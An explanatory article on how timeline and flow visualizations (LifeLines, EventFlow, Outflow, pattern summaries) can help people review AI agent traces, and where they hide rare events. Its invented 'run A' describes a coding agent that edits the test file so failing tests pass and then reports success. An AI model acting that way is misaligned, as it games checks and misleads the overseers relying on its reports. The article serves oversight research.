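# Event-sequence visualization and trace viewers for reviewing AI agent runs

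## What does an agent's run leave behind, and why is it hard to read?

Event-sequence visualization displays records of timed events, such as a patient's admissions and prescriptions, a shopper's clicks, or the logins and faults of a computer network. *Survey on Visual Analysis of Event Sequence Data* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2020) covers about a hundred studies of how to draw and analyse such records, all from before AI agents came into wide use. Agents also produce records of timed events when they run, and a trace viewer is a program that displays them. Its users are mostly developers who want to know why an agent failed, or evaluators who want to know how it got its result.

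An agent is a program that lets a language model choose tool calls in a loop. A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that opens a file, searches a code base or runs a command. Chatbots may use tools too, but *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for a system that decides for itself how to complete a task.

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) divides each turn of the loop into four entries: the prompt the program sends to the model, the model's response, the tool call the program makes from that response, and the tool's output. The program then adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation as the next prompt. The loop ends when the model responds with a final answer and no tool call.

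*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs that two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, save by default. The file formats differ, but both contain the user's messages, the text shown to the user, the tool calls with their arguments, the tool results, and session data such as the model's name. Every event has a timestamp, and every model call has a count of its input and output tokens (words or pieces of words). Both logs also have entries for the model's reasoning, but the text of these is encrypted, so a reader can follow what the agent did and what it told the user but has to guess at its reasoning.

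### Events, types and attributes

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the final report. Many papers call it a trajectory. A trace is the stored record of a run. An event is one recorded occurrence, with a type, a time and other attributes. An event sequence is a list of the events in one case, such as one patient or one run, in time order.

Process mining, which reconstructs business processes from their logs, has formal definitions of these terms. In *BINet* (2019), a log is a set of cases, and the event sequence of a case *c* is an element of *E*\*, the set of all sequences over the set of events *E*. Process miners use "trace" to mean only that sequence, whereas here it means the whole stored record, including prompts, outputs and metadata.

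Some events are points and others are intervals. In *The Diversity of Data and Tasks in Event Analytics*, Plaisant and Shneiderman (2016) give the purchase of a product as an example of a point and three weeks on a medication as an example of an interval. In an agent's trace, a user's message is a point and a one-minute test run is an interval. Often someone has to compute the interval from two points. Codex logs a tool's execution time, but Zhu and colleagues had to calculate it for Claude Code by subtracting the time of the call from the time of the result.

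The type is a short label, and the attributes hold everything else, such as the path of the file, the text of the change or the output of the command. Whoever designs the labelling scheme chooses the types, and that choice determines which differences a picture coloured by type can show. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) sorts the actions of three program-repair agents into eight categories, including "search", "generate fix" and "run tests", and 8.3% of the actions fitted none of them. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses nine types and labels a test run a "command", like anything else the agent runs in a terminal.

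### An invented run

Suppose an agent is told to fix a faulty function without changing the existing tests. We label its actions R for reading a file, S for searching, E for editing, T for running the tests and P for the final report. Each letter represents one whole turn of the loop as a single interval event. Run A is R S R E T E T P and takes 160 seconds.

| Step | Type | Seconds | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
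| 1 | R | 0–2 | reads a file |
| 2 | S | 2–5 | searches the code |
| 3 | R | 5–7 | reads another file |
| 4 | E | 7–27 | changes the code, without curing the fault |
| 5 | T | 27–87 | tests fail |
| 6 | E | 87–92 | changes the test file instead of the faulty code |
| 7 | T | 92–152 | tests pass |
| 8 | P | 152–160 | reports success |

Run B does the same task with the sequence R S R E T P. Its one edit fixes the code, the tests pass, and its report is accurate. In a set of 100 runs, 98 are like B and 2 are like A.

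### How long real traces are

Eight events fit on one line, but sessions are often much longer. Zhu and colleagues collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers, and the median session had 25 tool calls. One session in ten had 176 or more, and one in a hundred had 1,438 or more. A session can include many instructions, so a single instruction is closer to a run. The median per instruction was 2 tool calls, and the 99th percentile was 113. Zhu and colleagues collected the data from their own daily work, so other people's sessions may look different.

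Bouzenia and Pradel's agents, which are older, averaged 6, 29 and 34 turns of the loop per run. RepairAgent, which had the longest runs, averaged 22 turns when it succeeded and its limit of 40 when it failed. So failed runs, which a developer most wants to understand, can also leave the longest traces.

A token count can measure either the tokens a model processed during a run or the length of the record the run left. Bouzenia and Pradel report means from 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens per run, depending on the agent, and Hutter and Pradel repeat that range when they explain why raw logs are hard to follow. These figures measure what the model processed, so they count earlier context again each time the model rereads the conversation. In the median step that Zhu and colleagues logged, the model took in about 119,000 tokens of old context and 875 new ones, and wrote 214. A person reads the old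 context only once, and so has far less to read than these figures suggest, though still a lot. *IdeaTrail* (2026) gives the length of the stored record for 1,170 runs in which agents developed scientific ideas. Of these records, 98.5% exceed 64,000 tokens, and the longest has 255,865. About a third of that material lies outside the text of the messages.

Evaluations of the strongest agents go well beyond this. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) examines one run in which an agent had to write a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents, and a human operator sent 57 messages. The run totalled almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work.

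Length is one reason a transcript is hard to read. Pilditch and colleagues point out that a reviewer also has to connect events that are far apart in the transcript, and often needs expert knowledge to see that they are related. Event durations are also very uneven. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the median tool call took 0.3 seconds, while the 4% of calls that lasted over a minute took up 85% of all tool time. The imbalance is milder in Run A, where two test runs took 120 of the 160 seconds and the edit that matters took 5.

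Dubois and colleagues call reading every transcript in full impractical for large sets. They recommend sampling: read some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, choose transcripts with a range of scores and lengths, and look at perhaps five turns on either side of a moment of interest. In practice, people may do less than that. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot-checking. Sampling is sensible, but it can miss a run like run A, which has a passing score and an ordinary length, opens with a file read and a search, and ends with passing tests and a cheerful report.

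### What the reader is trying to do

Plaisant and Shneiderman list eight tasks for people who analyse event data, from reviewing a few records in detail to recommending what to do next. Five of these tasks matter most for agent runs.

The broadest goal in reading a run is to get an overview, which for the paper-writing agent meant asking how the research unfolded and what the tokens were used for. A reader may also want to find a particular step, such as the first edit after a failed test, or to compare runs. Shu and colleagues show two agents that would get the same pass/fail score because both solved the same programming task, though one took 10 steps without a failed action and the other took 49 steps with repeated failures and recoveries.

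Explaining an outcome is harder. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents for *From Watching to Steering*. The users complained that logs show isolated symptoms, such as a failed command, and leave them to reconstruct the cause. They also distrusted the summaries agents write of their own work and preferred to see the actions. In Run A, the agent's report is the least reliable event, which supports their distrust. *Annotrace* (2026) notes that a failure may begin long before the final output, and that a successful run may still contain wrong steps.

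The remaining task is to notice that something is wrong without knowing what to look for. A reader who already suspects that the agent changed the tests can search the trace for that step. Otherwise, the display has to make the step stand out, which it can do for some kinds of anomaly but not others.

### Rare steps and forbidden steps

A step can be anomalous because it is unusual or because the task didn't allow it, and it can be one without the other. Process mining has methods for finding both kinds. *Analyzing Business Process Anomalies Using Autoencoders* (2018) describes how an analyst can compare a log with a reference model of the process. If the model encodes the rules, this comparison exposes forbidden steps. When there is no reference model, some methods derive one from the log and use a threshold to handle infrequent behaviour. A frequency threshold exposes rare steps, but it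 can miss violations of a rule that most cases break.

In the set of 100 runs, the edit to the test file is both rare and forbidden, but the two don't always go together. If all 100 runs had tampered with the tests, the edit would be common and still forbidden. A legitimate second repair after a failed test would be rare in this set but allowed.

The other distinction is between anomalies in the order of events and anomalies in their content. *Control-flow anomaly detection by process mining-based feature extraction and dimensionality reduction* (2025) names three anomalies of order: unknown, skipped and wrongly ordered activities. Run A has none of them. Every event type is familiar, no step is missing, and a test run follows each edit. Its order is unusual only in that E T occurs twice, and an honest agent whose first repair had failed would leave the same eight letters. A filter for rare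 sequences would pick out run A because of that repetition, which has nothing to do with the fault. If the agent had changed the test file in its first edit, the sequence would be R S R E T P, the same as run B's, and the filter would miss it.

All 102 edits in the set have type E, including the two bad ones. A display that shows only types therefore cannot distinguish the bad edits from the rest, however well it is designed. *Detecting Surprising Situations in Event Data* (2022) makes the more general criticism that methods that use only the order of events ignore a wide range of other data.

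Showing an attribute as well helps the reader somewhat. Shu and colleagues store the target of each action separately from its type, so step 6 would appear as a file write to a test file. They also label its effect, which here would be "survived" because the change lasts to the end of the run, but they state that such labels do not show whether an action was correct. A test file as the target is also weak evidence of wrongdoing. Agents often edit tests for good reasons, so a viewer that coloured every such edit red would mostly mark legitimate work. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 23% of the commits by coding agents add or change test files, as do 37% of the 1,259 performance fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026). In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), where the task asked for new tests, agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps.

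*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* therefore screens for tampering by checking content. It looks for assertions (the lines that specify what a result must be) removed from an existing test file, added markers that skip a test, and code that passes the agent's version of the tests but fails the original ones. The last check would catch run A. A careful reader could also catch it from the trace alone, because the original tests failed at step 5 and the code did not change afterwards, but they would have to open steps 5, 6 and 7 and combine what they found.

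## How does a timeline show one history?

A timeline would put steps 5, 6 and 7 of run A side by side, in order and to scale. Much of what researchers know about timelines for single histories comes from LifeLines, which Plaisant, Milash and colleagues (1996) designed for the Maryland Department of Juvenile Justice. About 600 of the department's employees used its existing computer system to handle more than 50,000 cases of youth offending a year. To learn one youth's history, a case worker typed codes to call up lists and forms, then searched dozens of screens. At a training session, the designers heard that the trick was to find "the magic case", the one that happened to hold a lot of information. Clerks, field workers and detention staff entered the data over months or years with little contact between them. Their mistakes often went unnoticed, and delays were hard to spot because the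 dates were in tables.

### Bands, lines and icons

LifeLines first shows the whole record on one screen, with time running from left to right. Bands with alternating background colours separate the facets of the record, which for a young offender are cases, placements, case workers and reviews. Within a band, each case or placement appears as a horizontal line from its start to its end, and a point event such as a review appears as an icon.

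The thickness of a line shows how serious the offence is, and its darkness shows how far the case has gone through the system. In the designers' example, a boy has two cases of breaking and entering, one of car theft and one of attempted murder. The line for the car theft is of medium thickness, and it darkens when the case goes to court and again when the court finds him guilty. The line for the attempted murder is thick but pale, because nobody has decided that case yet.

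Clicking a line or icon opens the underlying document, so the overview also works as a menu. About 35 detail screens are one click away in the simple example, and about 100 in a more complex one. Clicking a placement highlights the case it belongs to, which a reader could not work out from the dates alone.

Zooming stretches only the time axis. If a record has too many lines for the screen, LifeLines moves them closer together and drops the labels, which leaves a silhouette of the record. Plaisant and colleagues preferred this to a scroll bar because users often forget to scroll, or don't realise that part of the picture is hidden.

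Medical records pose a similar problem. Their data is spread over many reports, and the intervals range from seconds to decades. In a mock-up of a patient's record, the line for a torn knee ligament gets thinner as the knee heals. Colour can highlight everything related to the knee, or everything one doctor did. In *LifeLines*, Plaisant, Mushlin and colleagues (1998) then built a version for patient records that shows problems, diagnoses, test results and medications as dots or lines.

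The designers showed the youth-justice prototype of LifeLines to about 60 staff, who also tried it on a few records based on real ones. The timelines exposed data-entry errors that would have been hard to find in the old system, and made it easier to see overdue reviews and cases left open by mistake. Most of the staff were enthusiastic, but a few worried about bias from the colours and line thicknesses. An uncertain entry looks more certain as a thick dark line than it does in a form. The staff did not do timed tasks on both systems, so the review doesn't show whether they worked better with LifeLines.

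Run A looks like this with one band per event type and four seconds to each letter:

```
          0         40        80        120       160 s
Read      RR
Search    S
Edit        EEEEE               E
Test             TTTTTTTTTTTTTTT TTTTTTTTTTTTTTT
Report                                          PP
```

The two test runs take up most of the picture, and the edit that matters appears between them as a single letter. If dark lines stood for failed tests and pale lines for passing tests, a reader would see a failure, a five-second edit and then a pass. That sequence might look suspicious, but as with the string of letters, the reader would have to open the edit to tell whether it was an honest repair.

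### The timeline against a table

In *Viewing personal history records*, Alonso, Rose and colleagues (1998) compared LifeLines with a table. Thirty-six participants each used one of the two displays to answer questions about personal histories. The LifeLines display was static, so its users could not zoom or open details.

People with LifeLines answered much faster overall, mainly because they were quicker on questions that asked them to compare intervals or connect events in different categories. Comparing two intervals in a table requires subtracting two pairs of dates, but on a timeline people can see which line is longer. The LifeLines group also did significantly better in a memory test afterwards (p < 0.004), and participants' ratings favoured LifeLines on nine of eleven satisfaction questions. A test of first impressions suggested that LifeLines can reduce some of the biases a tabular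 summary creates, which is some reassurance for the staff who feared the opposite.

The table came closer to the timeline on other kinds of question. Alonso and colleagues identify precise dates, the coding of attributes, and overlaps as weaknesses of the static timeline. A table prints each date, so readers don't have to estimate it. To address this, the final prototype for the department showed full labels and dates in a pop-up box and kept a text list of events below the timeline that users could filter by type. The same combination would suit an agent's run. The drawing of run A quickly shows that testing took far longer than editing, but the list is better for finding exactly when step 6 began.

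### Lining up many records

A timeline helps with one history, but many questions are about what tends to happen around a certain event. Wang (2010), in *Interactive Visualization Techniques for Searching Temporal Categorical Data*, gives the example of researchers who want to know whether patients had asthma attacks before or after their first pneumonia. On a calendar axis, the pneumonias are scattered over years, so the researchers have to zoom in on one patient, zoom out to find the next patient's pneumonia, and zoom in again, while remembering the earlier records.

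LifeLines2, which Wang developed, stacks the records with one row for each and draws every event as a coloured triangle. Its main addition is alignment by a sentinel event. The user picks an event type and an occurrence, such as the first pneumonia or the last. In each record, the program subtracts the time of that event from the time of every event and redraws the record. The sentinel events then form a vertical line at zero, with earlier events to the left and later ones to the right. Zooming in on that line enlarges the same part of every visible record.

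Wang tested alignment with 20 participants. Doctors were hard to recruit, so he invented records of graduate students' careers and recruited students, faculty and staff who knew graduate life. Each participant did four kinds of task both with and without alignment, using different data each time. They could use ranking and filtering in both cases.

| Task | Time with alignment | Errors with alignment |
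|---|---|---|
| Count students who submitted a paper within a month of their thesis proposal (5 records) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| The same question (20 records) | 65% faster | Fewer |
| Count students with at least three papers between proposal and defence | 2.9% difference, negligible | Fewer, but only at p ≤ 0.1 |
| Find the most common event within a month of a student's first paper | 62% faster | No significant difference |

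The first two rows suggest that alignment helps by reducing navigation. Five records fitted on the screen, so participants could answer without moving the display, and alignment helped them little. With 20 records, they had to zoom, pan and scroll a great deal, and alignment saved them much of that work. One participant said that without the feature he found himself aligning the records in his head. However, the tasks named the events of interest, so the results apply best to readers who already know which event to align on. A reviewer who doesn't know what went wrong may not know which event to choose.

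The same experiment also tested lines that show how long a condition probably lasted, with less success. Databases often record a lasting condition as a point because they hold only the date of the diagnosis, so LifeLines2 can draw a thin line from that point. These lines did not make participants significantly faster, and participants made more mistakes with them in the simpler of two tasks. One participant suggested that the lines led to mistakes because she trusted them and zoomed in less often to check, so she could misjudge an overlap that depended on a few pixels.

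### Aligning runs A and B

Suppose run B spends 40 seconds on its one edit and the same time as run A on every other step. Its first test run then starts at 47 seconds, and run A's starts at 27. Aligning the runs by the start of the first test run means subtracting 47 seconds from every time in run B and 27 from every time in run A.

| | Before zero | First test run | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
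| Run A | R S R E, from −27 s | 0 to 60 s | E 60–65 s, T 65–125 s, P 125–133 s |
| Run B | R S R E, from −47 s | 0 to 60 s | P 60–68 s |

To the left of zero, the two runs have the same steps in the same order, though run B was slower. They diverge at 60 seconds, when run B reports and run A goes back to editing, so the reader knows to open that step of run A first.

LifeLines2 removes any record that lacks the event chosen for alignment. Aligning all 100 runs by their second test run would leave only the two like run A, few enough to read easily. But aligning by the first test run would hide any run in which the agent never tested its work. A reviewer would probably want to see such a run, and the aligned rows would not show that it was missing.

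### One sentinel event or two

Dual-event alignment helps answer questions about what happened between two events by giving each event a fixed position in every row. Because the time between them varies from row to row, the program has to fit intervals of different lengths into the same space. Left justification keeps the original scale and leaves a blank before the second event, while stretching rescales the interval to fill the space.

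In *Evaluating Alignment Approaches in Superimposed Time-Series and Temporal Event-Sequence Visualizations*, Zhang, Di Bartolomeo and colleagues compared both methods with single-event alignment and with no alignment. They recruited participants online and showed each person one of the four layouts. Each row showed one day of blood glucose readings from a patient with type 1 diabetes, with meals marked on top. Participants answered six questions about charts with 3 rows and six about charts with 14.

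The clearest differences appeared with 14 rows. When participants had to count the days on which the patient had at least three high readings in a row between breakfast and lunch, 71% answered correctly with either kind of dual alignment, 25% with no alignment and 11% with single alignment. But when they had to find the longest gap between lunch and dinner, 88% were right with no alignment and 36% with stretching. This is unsurprising, since stretching removes the differences in length that they had to compare. Left justification preserves those differences, but people took 101 seconds with it, compared with 55 seconds without alignment.

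For events before or after a single meal, the layouts did not differ significantly in correctness. With 3 rows, tasks took 45 seconds with single alignment and 31 seconds without alignment. This seems to contradict Wang's result, but Zhang and colleagues point out that their displays were more complex, with readings and events on top of each other. The choice of data may also matter, because people eat lunch at roughly the same hour each day, so rows on a 24-hour axis are already partly aligned, whereas first pneumonias can be years apart.

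The numbers warrant some caution because Zhang and colleagues dropped 46 of their 108 accepted participants for apparently rushing, which left 14 to 18 people for each layout. They had also paid a bonus for finishing quickly, which may have encouraged the rushing.

In runs A and B, the two sentinel events could be the start of the first test run and the start of the report. These are 125 seconds apart in run A and 60 in run B. Stretching would make the two intervals equally wide, so the reader could easily compare T E T with a single T. It would also hide that the interval took about twice as long in run A.

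### Where a timeline runs out of room

Labels stop fitting first. On a chart 1,000 pixels wide, step 6 of run A is a bar about 31 pixels wide. The words "changes the test file instead of the faulty code" need around 300, so they would run across the bars that follow. Plaisant and colleagues found labelling hard to optimise, and their silhouette leaves the labels out until the user points at a line.

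Uneven timing causes more trouble. The first three steps of run A take only 7 of its 160 seconds, so the two file reads merge into one bar in the drawing above and look like a single read. Idle time makes this worse. If the user comes back eight hours later and types a new instruction, a chart of the whole session squeezes all of run A into about 6 pixels. Zooming in makes the steps visible again but hides the rest of the session. LifeLines can mark a crowded stretch with an icon that opens a more detailed timeline, but the reader has to notice the icon and open it. A program could instead give every step the same width, which keeps short steps visible but no longer shows how long each step took.

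A time axis also doesn't show which event caused which. In run A, the failed test led to the second edit, but the timeline shows only that the edit came after the test. Park and Choi (2014) proposed the V-Model, a timeline for patient histories that shows causal relations as well as events.

The last difficulty is fitting many records on a screen. With one row per run and 20 pixels per row, 100 runs need 2,000 pixels, so most readers would have to scroll. Nearly all of those rows would show the same steps as run B with slightly different timings. Sentinel events line up one or two steps in each row, but matching the remaining steps requires an alignment algorithm. EventFlow, a later program, saves space by merging records that share the same order of events.

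## How can thousands of histories be merged into one picture?

EventFlow merges records the way LifeFlow does, an earlier program from the Human-Computer Interaction Lab (HCIL) at the University of Maryland. LifeFlow's designer, Krist Wongsuphasawat, compares it in *Interactive Exploration of Temporal Event Sequences* (2012) to the executive summary of a long report. LifeFlow handles only point events, while EventFlow also handles intervals.

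### Merging from the first event onwards

The program lines the records up, by default at their first event, and merges them into a tree. Records that start with the same sequence of events share nodes until their sequences differ, where the tree branches. The program draws each node as a coloured vertical bar whose height is proportional to the number of records that reach it. The distance between neighbouring bars is proportional to the mean time between the two events.

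The set of 100 runs contains 604 events, but the tree needs only nine bars. The numbers below are the runs that reach each bar:

```
R100 → S100 → R100 → E100 → T100 ─┬→ P98
                                  └→ E2 → T2 → P2
```

On a display 500 pixels high, the first five bars take up the full height, and each bar on the lower branch is 10 pixels high, which is thin but visible. With 100,000 runs in the same proportions, the picture would look identical. But if only two runs in 100,000 were like run A, their bars would be a hundredth of a pixel high.

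The spacing can mislead. Suppose the other 98 runs have the same timing as run B, which spent 40 seconds on its first edit where run A spent 20. The mean gap between the first edit and the first test is then 39.6 seconds, and the tree applies it to both kinds of run. The gaps along the lower branch add up to place the final report at about 172 seconds, but in run A the report started at 152, and no run lasted longer than 160. Monroe, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues warn in *Exploring Point and Interval Event Patterns* (2012) that averaging can mask the timing of individual records. EventFlow therefore lists the individual records beside the tree, and users can limit each record to a chosen period before the program computes the averages.

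EventFlow draws an interval as two thin bars, one at the start and one at the end, with a paler colour between them. Where two intervals overlap, it mixes their colours, such as red and blue into purple, because vertical position already shows the branches. This works for up to three types of interval, so it could fail for an agent that runs many tools at once.

The tree stays small only if many records share the same order of events. Its branches never rejoin, so one extra event near the beginning keeps two records separate even if everything after it is the same. If one agent reads three files before its first edit and another reads four, the rest of their work appears twice in the tree.

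### Merging records that reach the same state

Outflow lets branches rejoin. Wongsuphasawat and Gotz developed it for cardiologists who had the records of 6,328 patients at risk of heart failure (*Exploring Flow, Factors, and Outcomes of Temporal Event Sequences with the Outflow Visualization*, 2012). A patient's state is the set of symptoms doctors have observed so far, out of 18 that count towards the diagnosis. Patients who have swollen ankles first and an enlarged heart later therefore arrive at the same node as patients who have them in the reverse order.

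Each node is a rectangle whose height is proportional to the number of patients, and the columns run from no symptoms on the left to many on the right. The width of a block between nodes shows the mean time the change took, and its colour shows the mean outcome, from red for bad to green for good. The size of the graph depends on the number of states, so nine million records may need no more room than nine. If five symptoms each occur once, patients can develop them in 120 different orders, but there are only 32 possible sets of symptoms.

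This merging loses some information about order. The reader can still see every route into a node, but the graph doesn't show which route the patients on a given exit had taken. If one order of symptoms led to more deaths, the colours after the node would average those patients with the others.

To decide which records to merge, Wongsuphasawat and Gotz assume that events persist and that their order doesn't matter. They also tried Outflow on 61 football matches, using the score as the state, and twelve participants quickly learned to use that version and answered questions about it accurately. Goals persist, but an agent's edits may not, since a later edit can undo an earlier one. Order also matters more for agents, because a test checks only the code that exists when it runs. Suppose an agent runs the tests before its only edit, in the order R S R T E P. After five steps it has done two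 reads, a search, an edit and a test, as run B has, so Outflow would put both in the same state even though only run B tested its fix.

What happens to run A depends on how the program treats repeated events. For the heart patients, Wongsuphasawat and Gotz kept only the first occurrence of each symptom. With that rule, run A loses its second edit and second test and becomes identical to run B. If the program instead counted every edit and test, as it would count goals, run A would branch off after the first test, as it does in LifeFlow. Process-mining flow diagrams usually merge events further, with one node for each event type.

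### Removing and replacing events

Another way to get a smaller picture is to simplify the records before merging them. *Temporal Event Sequence Simplification* (Monroe, Lan and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers at the US Army Pharmacovigilance Center did this with the records of 100 asthma patients. The researchers wanted to know whether doctors were prescribing long-acting beta agonists (LABAs) only when other treatments had proved ineffective, as they should. Hardly any two patients had the same sequence of prescriptions, so EventFlow first drew over 2,700 bars, a picture that people compared to confetti. The average bar took up 1.14% of the display's height, so it stood for little more than one patient.

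EventFlow offers several ways to simplify. Filtering removes whole records, event types, periods of time, or events with a particular attribute. Merging joins neighbouring intervals of one type into a single interval, or treats several types as one. With Find & Replace, the user draws a pattern of events and a simpler pattern to put in its place. The army researchers used a mixture of these:

| Step | Bars left |
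|---|---|
| Mark each patient's "new" LABA prescription | 2,724 |
| Remove irrelevant event types | 2,694 |
| Replace a LABA and a steroid prescribed together with one combined interval | 2,061 |
| Replace the marked prescription with a "New LABA" interval | 1,993 |
| Merge prescriptions less than 14 days apart | 1,450 |
| Treat similar drugs as one type | 1,332 |
| Align the records by the event of interest | 1,123 |
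| Keep only six months on either side | 491 |

The rest of the paper gives the final count as 492. Removing irrelevant types cut only 30 bars, while replacing the drug pairs and limiting the period each cut over 600. Some of the clutter had no medical meaning, because patients often refill a prescription a few days early or late, which leaves short overlaps and gaps in the data even though they take the drug continuously.

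In the simplified picture, the researchers saw at once that many patients had received no other treatment in the six months before their new LABA, which went against recommended practice. The average bar still covered only 2.08% of the height, or about two patients. So the improvement came more from having fewer events to draw than from patients sharing bars.

Monroe and colleagues measure complexity by the number of bars and their average height. Simpler pictures have fewer and taller bars. For the 100 runs, the original tree has nine bars with an average height of 67%. If a reviewer replaces every E T with F, for an attempted fix, run A becomes R S R F F P, run B becomes R S R F P, and the tree shrinks to seven bars. If the reviewer then merges repeated attempts into one, all 100 runs become R S R F P, and the tree has five full-height bars. Both measures improve with each step, but the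 last step removes every visible difference between the two kinds of run.

Monroe and colleagues recognise this danger. Someone with a specific question usually knows which events matter to it, but someone looking for new ideas can miss them by simplifying too far. The researchers therefore say users have to balance the measures against their judgement of the data's integrity.

A tool can also start with a simple picture. Mauriello, Shneiderman and colleagues (2016), in *Simplifying Overviews of Temporal Event Sequences*, found that EventFlow users often didn't know where to start with a crowded display. The researchers added a panel that suggests two event types, by default the pair that covers the most records. For experts, they built a matrix of small overviews, one for each event type and one for each pair of types.

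With the five types in our runs, the matrix would have 15 overviews. The one for E and T would show run A's repetition, but in the one for R and S, 100 runs would look identical. The default suggestion wouldn't help a reviewer choose a pair, because every type occurs in every run and all the pairs tie. The matrix avoids that problem by showing all the pairs at once. In a usability study with six participants, who were students and a professor, four felt at ease with the matrix immediately, and one liked that it showed where the complexity was. Mauriello and colleagues had not yet tested it with professional analysts.

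### Letting an algorithm choose the patterns

Simplifying by hand takes time and some knowledge of the data. Pattern-based summaries instead use an algorithm to extract patterns and show only those. *A Comparative Evaluation of Visual Summarization Techniques for Event Sequences* (Zinat, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes and compares three of these techniques: CoreFlow, SentenTree and Sequence Synopsis.

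CoreFlow builds a tree in three steps. It ranks the event types, for instance by how many sequences contain them, and adds the top one to the tree. It then splits the sequences into those that contain this event and those that don't. From the sequences that contain it, it removes everything up to the event's first occurrence. It repeats these steps on each group until no event reaches the minimum support, the smallest share of sequences an event must occur in to be included.

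Suppose CoreFlow breaks ties in favour of the event with the earlier average position. On the 100 runs, it picks R, S, R, E and T in turn. This leaves P in 98 runs and E T P in two. P occurs in all 100, so CoreFlow picks it next and trims the E T in front of it. The summary is R S R E T P for every run. Lowering the minimum support would not restore run A's extra steps, because the trimming removes them before the threshold could affect them.

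SentenTree, designed to summarise tweets, also ranks and divides, but it searches the stretches that CoreFlow would discard and draws a graph in which branches can rejoin. It could therefore find the extra E T if the minimum support were 2% or lower.

Sequence Synopsis sorts the sequences into groups and represents each group by one pattern. Chen, Xu and Ren (2018), in *Sequence Synopsis*, choose the patterns by the principle of minimum description length. The idea is that a good summary lets someone reconstruct the data from a few short patterns and a short list of corrections. The cost to minimise is:

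L(C) = Σ len(P) + α Σ edits(s, P) + λ|C|

- C is the summary, a set of patterns, each with the group of sequences it represents.
- P is a pattern, and len(P) is the number of events in it. The first sum covers all the patterns.
- s is an original sequence, and edits(s, P) is the number of events someone would have to add or remove to turn its group's pattern P into s. The second sum covers all the sequences.
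- |C| is the number of patterns.
- α sets how much the corrections count, and λ is an extra charge for each pattern.

The algorithm keeps merging groups as long as each merge lowers the total score. For the 100 runs, a summary with the single pattern R S R E T P has a length of 6. The 98 runs like B need no corrections, and the two like A need two additions each, so the score is 6 + 4α + λ. Giving run A its own pattern removes the corrections and makes the score 14 + 2λ. If α is 1 and λ is 0, the single pattern has the lower score, 10 compared with 14, so the algorithm merges run A into run B's group and the summary has no separate pattern for it. If α is 3 and λ is still 0, the single pattern's score rises to 18, so run A keeps its own pattern.

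With α at 1 and λ at 0, run A's sequence gets its own pattern as soon as five runs share it. The number of runs like B doesn't matter, because they add nothing to the cost. A minimum support of 5% would require 5,000 runs with A's sequence in a set of 100,000. Sequence Synopsis is therefore more likely to give a small group in a large set its own pattern, but a single run gets one only if it is very unusual or α is very high.

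### Comparing the three summaries

Zinat and colleagues rebuilt the three algorithms and drew their output in the same style, so that differences in design would not affect the comparison. They used six datasets of 40 to 1,000 sequences, including hospital records, a basketball match and professors' careers. For each dataset, they collected three known findings, mostly from earlier publications, and made summaries at six levels of detail. For CoreFlow and SentenTree, they set these levels by varying the minimum support from 5% to 30%.

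Each of the 180 participants worked with one dataset at one level of detail. They saw static pictures from all three techniques and rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each picture matched each finding.

| Technique | Mean rating | Share of the "missing key events" comments |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence Synopsis | 3.86 | 15.2% |
| SentenTree | 3.35 | 38.2% |
| CoreFlow | 2.95 | 46.5% |

The differences were statistically significant but modest. The best and worst techniques differed by about a third of a standard deviation, and even the best scored below the middle of the scale. Participants commented most often on missing events, followed by numbers that didn't match the finding. SentenTree's ratings also fell as its minimum support rose and its pictures lost detail.

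Sequence Synopsis took people the longest to read. It received the largest share of both the comments that a picture was hard to understand and the comments that a picture was easy to understand. Some participants liked having separate columns of steps, while others struggled to add up information across them. On the largest dataset, it took about an hour to compute, while the others took less than a minute.

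For reviewers of agent runs, the ratings are only indirect evidence. Participants read each finding before they judged the picture, so they didn't have to discover anything. The anomalies were also fairly common. For example, only about half of 215 injured children went through the steps of an examination in the right order, and 8 of the 40 professors had no publications or conferences after their promotion. A summary can show deviations of that size and still leave out something that happened in 2% of cases.

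### What a 5% cut-off removes

Guo and colleagues distinguish analysts who want common patterns from those who want rare outliers. A frequency threshold suits the first group. Hiding every branch with fewer than 5% of the runs removes the branch E T P from the LifeFlow tree of our 100 runs, along with both runs like A. The six remaining bars have an average height of 99.7%, and the only sign of the missing runs is that the last bar is 10 pixels shorter than the others.

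EventFlow's main protection is that users can reverse their simplifications. They can undo merges, save a simplified version as a separate dataset, and cancel past replacements from a list. Monroe and colleagues deliberately oversimplified their basketball match at first by treating all rebounds as one type, then separated out the offensive rebounds again when a question required them. But undoing a step helps only if the reviewer suspects that it hid something. A viewer could make reviewers more likely to suspect this by showing the number of hidden runs next to the tree.

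Reviewers can also use the filters to remove the typical records. In a study of 1,000 patients on opioids, army researchers saw that most short-term users had only one short episode of treatment. They removed those patients, over 60% of the total, with a single click, then checked whether any of the rest were really long-term users. For our runs, clicking the P98 bar and removing the runs it represents would leave the two like A, whose bars would then fill the display.

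Searching works when the reviewer can describe the pattern. The asthma researchers wondered whether they needed to extract their data again, because some patients had received a LABA before the prescription labelled as their first. A search narrowed the 100 patients to 26. Filtering by type and time left 35 bars, from which the researchers could see that a stricter definition would exclude only one patient.

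EventFlow can also search for the absence of an event, so a reviewer could find runs in which no test follows the last edit. HCIL's project page, *EventFlow*, describes an analyst who used the program to find 27 common deviations from the standard protocol for assessing trauma patients. Wongsuphasawat developed a search for people who are less sure what they want. It separates exact matches from near ones and ranks the results by similarity. A reviewer could enter run B's sequence and read the least similar runs first.

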